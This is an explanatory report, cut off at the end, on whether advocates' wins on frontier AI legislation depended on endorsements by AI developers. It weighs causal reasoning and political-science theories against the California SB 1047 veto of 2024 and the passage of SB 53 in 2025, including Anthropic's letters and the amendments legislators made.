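# Did outside advocates' AI policy wins depend on endorsement by frontier developers?

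## What the question asks and how evidence could answer it

Frontier AI regulation concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them, usually called frontier developers. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states and the European Union have considered rules that would require frontier developers to publish their safety procedures, report dangerous incidents or admit outside auditors.

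Much of the pressure for such rules comes from advocates who don't build frontier models, including the campaign groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They propose bills, look for legislators to sponsor them, and campaign for votes and signatures. Some developers have endorsed the same measures. The leading example is SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency for large AI developers. Anthropic (2025) announced its support for the bill on 8 September 2025, while large technology trade groups were lobbying against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*.

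There are two competing explanations for a victory like this. One is that the advocates already had the votes, and the company endorsed a bill it expected to become law anyway. The other is that legislators and the governor wanted at least one major developer's consent before they would act, so the advocates won only what that developer would accept. Advocates who believe the first explanation will focus on persuading legislators and the public, and can ask for more than the companies like, while those who believe the second will look for a friendly developer and limit their proposals to what it will support.

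An endorsement is a developer's public statement that a named bill should pass or that an executive should sign it, or the developer's signature on a voluntary code. Anthropic's statement on SB 53 qualifies because it ends by encouraging California to pass the bill. Staying neutral doesn't count, nor does having lawyers privately suggest wording to a legislator, although either may help a bill advance. An endorsement is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. The evidence for this is always indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had kept silent.

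### Four outcomes

An endorsement may decide one outcome without affecting another. The most obvious outcome is whether a legislature passes the measure, and a developer's support could reassure members who worry about harming a local industry. In an American state, the governor can then veto the bill. Because one person makes that decision, an endorsement that changed few votes in the legislature may still strongly influence the governor.

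The prospect of a developer's endorsement can separately affect a bill's text. Developers often want narrowing, meaning amendments that reduce whom a bill covers, what it requires or what it can punish, and a company can offer its support in return. The bill then changes before the company endorses it. For example, legislators may make the changes in June in return for a statement that the company publishes in September, and a study that looks only at what happened after September would miss the effect.

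Another question is whether companies obey the rules once they exist. A statute binds companies whether or not they supported it, so their consent matters less here than under a voluntary scheme such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose whether to sign. Early compliance is weak evidence about how a law passed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, but a company whose practices were already close to the rules could have done that whatever it had said about the bill.

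### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A cause is necessary for an event if the event would not have happened without it. It is sufficient if adding it, with everything else unchanged, was enough to bring the event about. A contributing cause helps bring the event about but may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose a bill needs 41 votes and gets 60, five of them because of an endorsement. The endorsement contributed but was not necessary, because the bill would have passed with the other 55 votes. If the bill had received only 43 votes, including those five, the endorsement would have been necessary. "Pivotal" means necessary in this sense.

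Since certainty about such things is rare, statisticians turn the question into a probability. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a case where the cause was present and the event happened, the event would not have happened without the cause. Write p1 for the chance of enactment with the endorsement and p0 for the chance without it. Under two assumptions,

probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

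If p1 were 0.8 and p0 were 0.6, to use invented numbers, the result would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An example of 100 bills in the same position, all endorsed, shows why the difference is divided by p1. Eighty become law, and 60 of those would have become law anyway, so the other 20, a quarter of the 80, owe their enactment to the endorsement. An endorsement can therefore improve a bill's chances a good deal and still have been unnecessary for three out of four of the bills that become law.

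One assumption is that an endorsement never causes a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed. This could be false, because legislators may distrust a rule that a large company likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was aware of this risk. He said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the company did not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it. If endorsements sometimes backfire, the formula gives only the minimum share of wins that depended on endorsement. With the same invented numbers, 40 of the 100 bills would fail without the endorsement, and it might cause all 40 to pass while causing 20 others to fail. Eighty would still pass, but half of them would have depended on the endorsement. The true share could then be anywhere between 25% and 50%.

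The other assumption, that nothing else explains both the endorsement and the outcome, is more doubtful, since companies can see which bills are doing well and may endorse those. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that popular bills pass 90% of the time and unpopular ones 30%, and that endorsements have no effect. If 80 of every 100 endorsed bills are popular, but only 20 of every 100 unendorsed ones are, then 78% of endorsed bills pass and 42% of unendorsed ones do. The formula gives 0.46 for those rates, even though the endorsements had no effect.

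The answer also depends on what the company would have done instead of endorsing the bill. If it would have stayed silent, p0 might be 0.6 and the probability of necessity 0.25, but if it would have campaigned actively to kill the bill, p0 might be 0.3 and the probability of necessity 0.625. People who say advocates need the industry's consent often mean that advocates can't win against its opposition. Even where a developer's endorsement made little difference, its opposition might have defeated the bill.

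For a bill that failed without an endorsement, the reverse question is whether an endorsement would have been sufficient to save it. Under the same assumptions, the probability that it would have been is (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), which is 0.5 when p1 is 0.8 and p0 is 0.6. Nobody can measure p1 and p0 for a single statute, and there are too few AI laws to estimate them from averages. The formulas are useful mainly for showing what to look for, which is the bill's chance of becoming law as of the day before the company spoke.

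### Why influence is hard to see

Companies bargain in private, and neither side has much reason to publish what it offered. Legislators also leave out whatever they expect the industry to fight, in which case there may be no bargaining to find. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002), a study of American employers and the early welfare state, distinguishes two kinds of business power. Firms exercise instrumental power through lobbying, campaign money and friends in office. Structural power comes from politicians' fear that firms will invest elsewhere, and it can work without any lobbying. Hacker and Pierson argue that structural power is greater in a decentralised federal system, because a firm can leave a state more easily than the country. Structural power chiefly affects which proposals get a hearing, while instrumental power more often affects the detailed design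 of a bill.

They also warn against counting wins when the set of options was narrow. If only two mild bills have a realistic chance of passing and the advocates' favourite passes, the advocates have won the vote, but the companies may have had more to do with the absence of a stronger bill.

A company that endorses a bill late may not have wanted it. In *The “Problem of Preferences”*, Broockman (2012) studied business groups in the fight over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people that Congress passed in 1965. He found that key groups and their political allies opposed the programme in any form. As its passage became likely, they promoted more limited ways of subsidising care for the aged, and their statements from that period are easy to mistake for support. The White House guest list for the signing ceremony included no business representatives. Broockman draws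 a parallel with the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which many drug companies backed in exchange for concessions although they appear to have preferred no Act at all. He recommends tracking what an actor says at different times and to different audiences. For an AI developer, that means checking whether its position changed as a bill became more likely to pass.

However, *Misrepresented Interests*, a later study of the same Medicare fight, finds that businesses were deeply divided and argues that scholars have wrongly dismissed real business support for moderate reform as a pretense. A company that endorses a policy late may be conceding that it will be adopted anyway, or may simply like the final text better than the earlier one.

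### When business consent matters

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and their views are further apart. In an American state, the veto players are normally the two legislative chambers and the governor. Companies have no formal veto, so a developer's consent can decide a bill's fate only through someone who has a formal say, such as a governor who will not sign a bill that every major developer opposes. If a bill did depend on developers' consent, there should be a particular official whose decision depended on it, which makes the claim easier to check.

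The economist Bruce Yandle published a bolder theory while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle made the stronger claim that durable social regulation needs both kinds of supporter. He added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. His main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers in all new coal-fired power plants, whether or not they burned dirty coal. This pleased both producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups.

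In Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers, AI safety groups could be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. A developer that already publishes its safety procedures loses little when the law requires it to, and may gain if rivals have to catch up. The theory predicts that advocates alone will not win lasting rules, so even one durable law from which no company stood to profit would count against it. Yandle also describes the bootleggers as "much less visible" than the Baptists, which fits quiet help with drafting better than a public announcement of support. Evidence that a developer stood to profit from a law would not show that its support was necessary.

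Other researchers expect the answer to vary with public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business tends to prevail on questions that voters ignore, where expertise and access matter most, and that its advantage shrinks when an issue becomes prominent. If so, developers would have more say in a dispute over audit standards that few voters follow than in a public fight over chatbots and children.

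The best numbers on the general question come from the EU. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) covers 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. In 95 structured interviews, the officials responsible identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 lobbying positions on them along scales from 0 to 100. They also placed the final outcome and the fallback, which is where policy would have ended up if the proposal had failed. An actor's success is the distance from its position to the fallback minus the distance from its position to the outcome. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no new limit and stood at 0, which was also the fallback. Environmental groups stood at 100 and the outcome was about 75, so the groups scored +75 and the manufacturers −75.

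Across all the issues, citizen groups averaged about +25 and business actors about −2, and about 65% of citizen groups gained relative to the fallback, compared with 39% of business actors. Business did better where lobbyists disagreed little (about +10, compared with −9 where conflict was high) and where the European Parliament was only consulted (+24, compared with −3 where it was a co-legislator). The gap between business and citizen groups remained after statistical controls for expertise, media attention and distance from the Commission's own position.

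These results are evidence against the idea that outsiders always need business support, but they apply only imperfectly to AI bills. Dür and colleagues measured success, which they note need not mean influence, since an actor may get what it wants by luck. They also measured it only from the point when the Commission published a proposal. *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, by the same researchers (Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen), lists first among the objections to their finding that it may miss business victories at the earlier, agenda-setting stage. The Commission also tends to propose only what it expects to pass. Of 125 proposals from 2008, 108 had passed and eight had lapsed or been withdrawn when the researchers counted. Far more bills fail in American legislatures, which leaves more room for an endorsement to matter.

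### What each kind of evidence can prove

Political scientists use process tracing to judge causes inside a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) builds on work by Stephen Van Evera to set out four tests, which differ in how much it proves when a hypothesis passes or fails. The last column below applies them to the claim that an endorsement was pivotal for a governor's signature.

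| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The governor signed soon after the endorsement |
| Hoop | Still in the running | Eliminated | The governor was still undecided when the company spoke |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A memo makes the signature conditional on a developer's support |
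| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | Rarely one fact; usually several tests together |

Collier cautions that the categories are only a guide, and that the same fact can count as a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what else the researcher knows. In a 2019 addendum, he also stressed that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Here, for example, advocates may have won over the legislature on their own, while a developer's support persuaded the governor.

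Collier recommends starting with a timeline, and the order of events is the most useful hoop test. An endorsement that came after the final vote cannot have caused that vote, unless the company had privately promised its support earlier, but it could still have affected whether the bill was signed. Votes taken before the endorsement give a rough estimate of p0. If both chambers had already passed much the same text by wide margins, the bill probably did not need the endorsement to get through the legislature. If an early vote was narrow, or a large later amendment sent the bill back for another vote, it remains unclear whether the bill needed the endorsement.

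Researchers can trace influence over a bill's text by comparing successive versions and finding out who asked for each change. If a developer requests particular wording in a letter and that wording appears in the next draft, the letter is nearly conclusive evidence that the developer influenced the text. It is weaker evidence that the developer affected whether the bill passed, because the bill might have passed unamended. A resemblance between the text and a developer's position proves little by itself, since legislators may have taken the same idea from an expert report.

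The veto player's statements deserve close reading, particularly veto messages and signing statements. If a governor names a developer's support as a reason for signing, that is strong evidence that the support mattered, though governors choose their public reasons with an audience in mind. Not mentioning a developer's support is weaker evidence that it didn't matter, because few politicians would want to admit that they waited for a company's permission.

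The remaining evidence comes from comparing similar bills. An unendorsed bill that became law shows that endorsement is not always necessary, and an endorsed bill that died shows that it is not always sufficient. But two bills seldom differ only in who endorsed them. A later bill may be milder, or the same governor may face a different election. Collier notes that such matched comparisons urgently need evidence from within each case.

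## California's SB 1047: passed by the legislature and vetoed in 2024

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, and Anthropic had given it only qualified approval. The bill's passage is evidence that advocates can win a legislative vote without the endorsement of most large developers, but the veto fits the view that they need that endorsement for a bill to become law.

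### What the bill required

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three sponsors, all outside advocates: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode. The bill included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own. That idea came from the Economic Security group, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

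The safety rules would have applied only to models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) noted that this definition would last until January 2027 and shift over time. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes the covered models as just beyond the flagship models of the day, such as GPT-4.

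The bill would have required developers of such models to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol" (a safety framework) and to have a way to shut down any model under their control. Every year, they would also have had to undergo a third-party audit and submit a statement of compliance.

The bill also dealt with liability for "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products don't injure people. SB 1047 would have applied that standard to these harms and told courts to consider the developer's protocol. If terrorists used a model to attack a power grid, for example, a developer with a careless protocol would have been more likely to share the liability than one with a good protocol.

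Kohler and Klaus summarise the arguments on each side. Opponents thought the danger was imaginary and the bill would damage California's industry, especially small developers who build on freely released models. They also considered national security a federal responsibility and wanted legislators to deal with disinformation and job losses first. Supporters replied that most large developers had already promised to test their models and plan for safety, both in commitments brokered by the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They said the bill would only make those promises binding. That would still be a real change, because a company can revise a voluntary promise whenever it likes.

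### Developers' positions and the August amendments

Astral Codex Ten lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents of the bill. TechYes reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener about a week before the Assembly's final vote. OpenAI wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was the only head of a frontier developer to clearly endorse the bill. The advocates may have won his endorsement themselves, since Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, was also xAI's safety adviser. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's support.

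Anthropic's position changed over the summer. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, and said it might do so if they made only some.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement". The bill as then drafted would have required developers to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic warned of a substantial risk that regulators would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, because best practices did not yet exist. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework and still found many ambiguities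 when they first applied it to a product.

Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own plans and to hold them responsible if a catastrophe showed that a plan was inadequate. This would give developers a reason to use what they know about their own systems. The weakness of liability is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the company can pay.

The committee amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the result, based mostly on the company's assessment a week later.

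| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Limit action before any harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly met: enforcement before harm became much narrower, but injunctions remained |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly met: the division went, but the state's Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
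| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to collect information about large customers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | Not met |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not met |

The most important change limited the attorney general's powers. After the amendments, he could hold developers liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He could no longer seek large penalties simply because a company's precautions looked inadequate, but he could still ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to comply with any part of the bill before harm had occurred.

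Anthropic clearly influenced the text. It made its requests in writing three weeks before the amendments, and several of them appeared in the next draft. Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the sponsors, also credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Other critics also worried about a new agency with vague powers, so the division might have been cut even without Anthropic's letter. The clause linking liability to the quality of a protocol is more specific, so it is less likely to be a coincidence.

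In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version of the bill halfway between the original and its own proposal. It wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was "not certain of this". It also criticized the bill's proponents for paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

Amodei's letter falls short of an endorsement because he never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though Astral Codex Ten counts it as support. When reporters asked for comment a week later, Anthropic referred them to the letter. Wiener had conceded a good deal without securing the company's endorsement.

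### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Two Assembly committees then approved it, by 8–0 on 18 June and 9–1 on 2 July. All three votes came before Anthropic's first letter and before the bill was narrowed in August.

The full Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48–16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* instead gives 41–9, and Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten.

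SB 1047 passed the 80-member Assembly with 48 votes, seven more than the 41 it needed. Anthropic's August letter was necessary there only if it won over at least eight of the members who voted yes. Nothing on record suggests that it did, and the earlier votes suggest that the bill already had broad support.

The effect of the amendments is harder to judge. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to about nine even though the bill had become milder, which suggests that the campaign against it was working. Without the amendments, the Assembly vote might have been closer.

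Pressure from members of Congress also failed to stop the bill in the Assembly. In a letter dated 19 August, they told Speaker Robert Rivas that the bill still had substantial problems after the amendments (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Rivas and Wicks both voted for it nine days later.

A legislature can therefore pass a bill like this over the objections of most large developers. The case doesn't show whether it could if all of them objected, since Musk supported the bill and Anthropic had not opposed it outright. The bill also passed the Assembly with fewer than the 54 votes, two-thirds of the chamber, needed to override a veto, so Newsom's decision was likely to be final.

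### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict with large models because it would apply the same standards to their most basic uses as to high-risk ones. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

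Newsom rejected the argument, made by opponents of the bill, that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention any developer's position.

Supporters of the bill doubted that these were his real reasons. Astral Codex Ten claims that nobody on either side had asked for stricter rules on small models, and that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would spare such models. Newsom's message described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies", which the blogger thezvi said mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. The supporters' doubts are somewhat strengthened by Newsom's decision in 2025 to sign SB 53, which also singles out large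 developers. A size threshold alone was evidently not enough to make him reject a bill, although it may have bothered him more in one with heavier duties.

Newsom had also heard from many opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet as opponents. After the bill passed, eight organisations jointly asked Newsom to veto it, according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Members of Congress had written to him on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also publicly opposed the bill.

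Much less is known about what happened in private. In August Newsom's office told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that he would judge the bill on its merits. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Newsom vetoed it to repay Ron Conway, an investor and political ally who apparently lobbied against it. Conway had helped organise the technology industry behind Newsom in the 2021 recall election and had given $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office. This explanation is plausible, but the donation shows only that Conway had access to the governor, not why Newsom vetoed the bill. The blog's sources are anonymous people on the losing side, and its author admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared about the bill.

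Newsom vetoed the bill despite public support for it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill, accused Newsom of disregarding the public's views in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), published on the day of the veto. The companies opposing the bill got the result they wanted, although Pepper Culpepper's theory implies that business should have struggled in such a public fight. Perhaps most voters had an opinion about the bill but did not care enough to punish a governor for vetoing it.

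### Whether a clear endorsement would have saved the bill

The main reason to think a stronger letter from Anthropic could have changed the outcome is that Newsom had not announced his decision when the company wrote to him. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which shows that he cared about the industry's health. If he was worried about driving those companies away, a request to sign from a leading one might have reassured him, but Amodei gave him a list of pros and cons. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Newsom signed it. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that he preferred the later bill.

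Other evidence suggests that a full endorsement from Anthropic would not have changed Newsom's decision. Musk had already endorsed the bill with no visible effect, though this is only weak evidence about Anthropic because Musk was a well-known critic of the Democrats' approach to regulation and Newsom is a Democrat. More important, Newsom already had a letter in which Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs and that companies like itself could manage the burden. A full endorsement would have removed some doubt but given him little new information about whether leading developers could operate under the rules.

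An endorsement from Anthropic would not have answered Newsom's stated objections either. He complained that the bill ignored small models, whereas Anthropic liked that it largely exempted smaller companies. In July the company had even asked for a power to raise the size threshold, which would have left even fewer models covered. If Newsom meant what he wrote, Anthropic would have been endorsing a feature he disliked.

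If Newsom's reasons were political, a full endorsement from Anthropic would have had to outweigh opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Pelosi and some of his own donors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had a 20% chance of signing the bill and that the endorsement would have raised this to 30%. Given that he vetoed it, the probability that the endorsement would have saved the bill is 0.1 / 0.8, or about 13%. The estimate would be higher if Anthropic had more influence over him, but nothing on record shows that his signature depended on the company's support.

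Anthropic also probably would not have endorsed the same bill. It had promised support only if legislators made every change it asked for, and it was still criticising the text a year later. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. To win Anthropic's clear support in 2024, Wiener would probably have had to give up more of the remaining enforcement powers, and perhaps the whistleblower and cloud-computing provisions. Newsom might have found that milder bill easier to sign whether or not Anthropic endorsed it.

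Newsom most likely rejected the bill because of its content, the breadth of the opposition, or both. Developers' opposition may still have been decisive. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had stayed neutral, the industry would have been much less united against the bill, and signing it would have carried less political risk. An endorsement from Anthropic alone would have changed his situation much less.

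## California's SB 53: the endorsement and the law of 2025

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder bill by the same author. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September. Before the endorsement, legislators had finished changing the text and Newsom's staff had helped negotiate it, so he would probably have signed it anyway. AI companies had more influence over what the law requires, because legislators removed several of the provisions they disliked.

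### The working group and the July bill

According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024 and asked it for workable rules based on evidence about what the models can do. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047. Wiener recalled on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that the group included two opponents of that bill and one person more sympathetic to it.

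While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, the public computing cluster CalCompute and whistleblower protections. He promised to consider adding more once the experts had reported. This early version passed the Senate 37–0 on 28 May 2025, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. It did not yet include safety frameworks or incident reports, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the law that Newsom eventually signed.

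The working group published its final report on 17 June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, and that governments can't make good policy if companies keep that knowledge to themselves. Its example was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report dangerous incidents to the government, while users could report incidents voluntarily. It also favoured independent evaluation of models, and whistleblower protection that covers dangerous conduct even when it is legal.

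These recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out. The main difference was that the report hardly discussed legal liability, which had been central to SB 1047. Wiener also dropped liability from SB 53. In the Lawfare interview, he called SB 1047 a liability law, said "That didn't fly", and called SB 53 a transparency law.

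In early July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include much of the report. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a "safety and security protocol" and a report on the risks of each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee strengthened this version on 16 July and passed it 10–0. The committee added annual third-party audits to check whether developers followed their own protocols, but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. It also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that compared the drafts, judged the bill to be at its strongest that month.

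### What legislators removed

The bill still contained the audits on 20 August, when it came before the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). Twice a year this committee decides in private which bills to send to the full Assembly and which to hold indefinitely. It released SB 53 on 29 August without the audits and with a revenue threshold five times as high. A longer set of amendments followed on 5 September. The table compares the July bill with the final text, using the committee analyses of 16 July and 11 September and the Public Press's comparison.

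| Provision | After the July amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Frontier developers below that threshold | Exempt | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
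| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries go confidentially to the state |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage |

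Under the final text, a developer that discovers a theft of model weights doesn't have to report it under this provision until somebody has been hurt. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and retrain the model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that a thief could train away a model's safeguards. The harm might come months after the theft, so the change removed an early warning.

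The audits were the "verify" half of the working group's motto. Without them, the state depends largely on what companies disclose and what their employees reveal. The 5 September amendments also reduced the number of employees who can safely come forward. The San Francisco Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Its follow-up on whistleblowers describes the final law as weaker than the federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which cover contractors and any safety hazard.

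That article also claims that the law protects AI workers only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The exception is broader than this suggests. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a covered employee may report activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, and may also report breaches of the law's disclosure rules. Neither kind of report requires anyone to have been hurt. The law's focus on catastrophes still leaves out many ordinary safety problems.

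The new maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full duties. The Public Press counted five such companies, all in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

A few changes made the bill stricter. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing why a catastrophe had to involve 100 people, and the final text lowered the number to 50. The changes also gave smaller frontier developers some duties, though their transparency report covers little more than a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

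### Who asked for the changes

Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for most of the late amendments. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the Public Press that they came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group whose members include large AI companies. Wiener told the outlet on 17 September that he couldn't recall many of the details. His staff would not say who had taken part in the discussions, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

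*How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025), a Politico article, reconstructs the negotiations. An AI-generated abstract of the article attributes both the removal of the audits and the higher revenue threshold to lobbying by venture capital groups and large companies, and contrasts these groups with Anthropic. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with Anthropic never having publicly objected to the audits in SB 53.

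Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team on the whistleblower protections, citing bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. Gandhi thought they had a point, since protecting too many people would make it easier for some to use the law unfairly. Encode therefore seems to have accepted some narrowing of the protections on its merits, although other supporters did not. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft, said that if this was the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

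"Technical assistance" could mean correcting a definition or proposing a whole clause, so Anthropic's part is hard to judge. Its endorsement suggests that it did not want all the cuts, because it asked for developers to disclose more about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. The amendments of 5 September had just simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A company that had privately sought those cuts might still ask for the opposite in public, with little to lose, but the simpler explanation is that others wanted them.

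However, SB 53 gave Anthropic three things Wiener had refused it in 2024. Developers have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, cloud providers don't have to collect information about large customers, and whistleblower protection is narrower. The 15-day limit was already in the July bill, so Anthropic did not win it through late bargaining over its endorsement. Wiener may have remembered the company's earlier letter and avoided repeating the argument. Only the whistleblower change clearly came in September, and Gandhi's account suggests several companies wanted it.

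By 5 September, Governor Newsom's staff had also helped shape the final draft of the bill he would have to sign. At the hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration" before the latest amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, who also testified, said the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Neither specified what the administration had asked for.

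### Where the other companies stood

Wiener had sought the largest developers' support early. In July he wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for suggestions, according to Project Liberty's newsletter *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025), which drew on Politico's reporting. Most of the companies neither endorsed the bill nor publicly opposed it.

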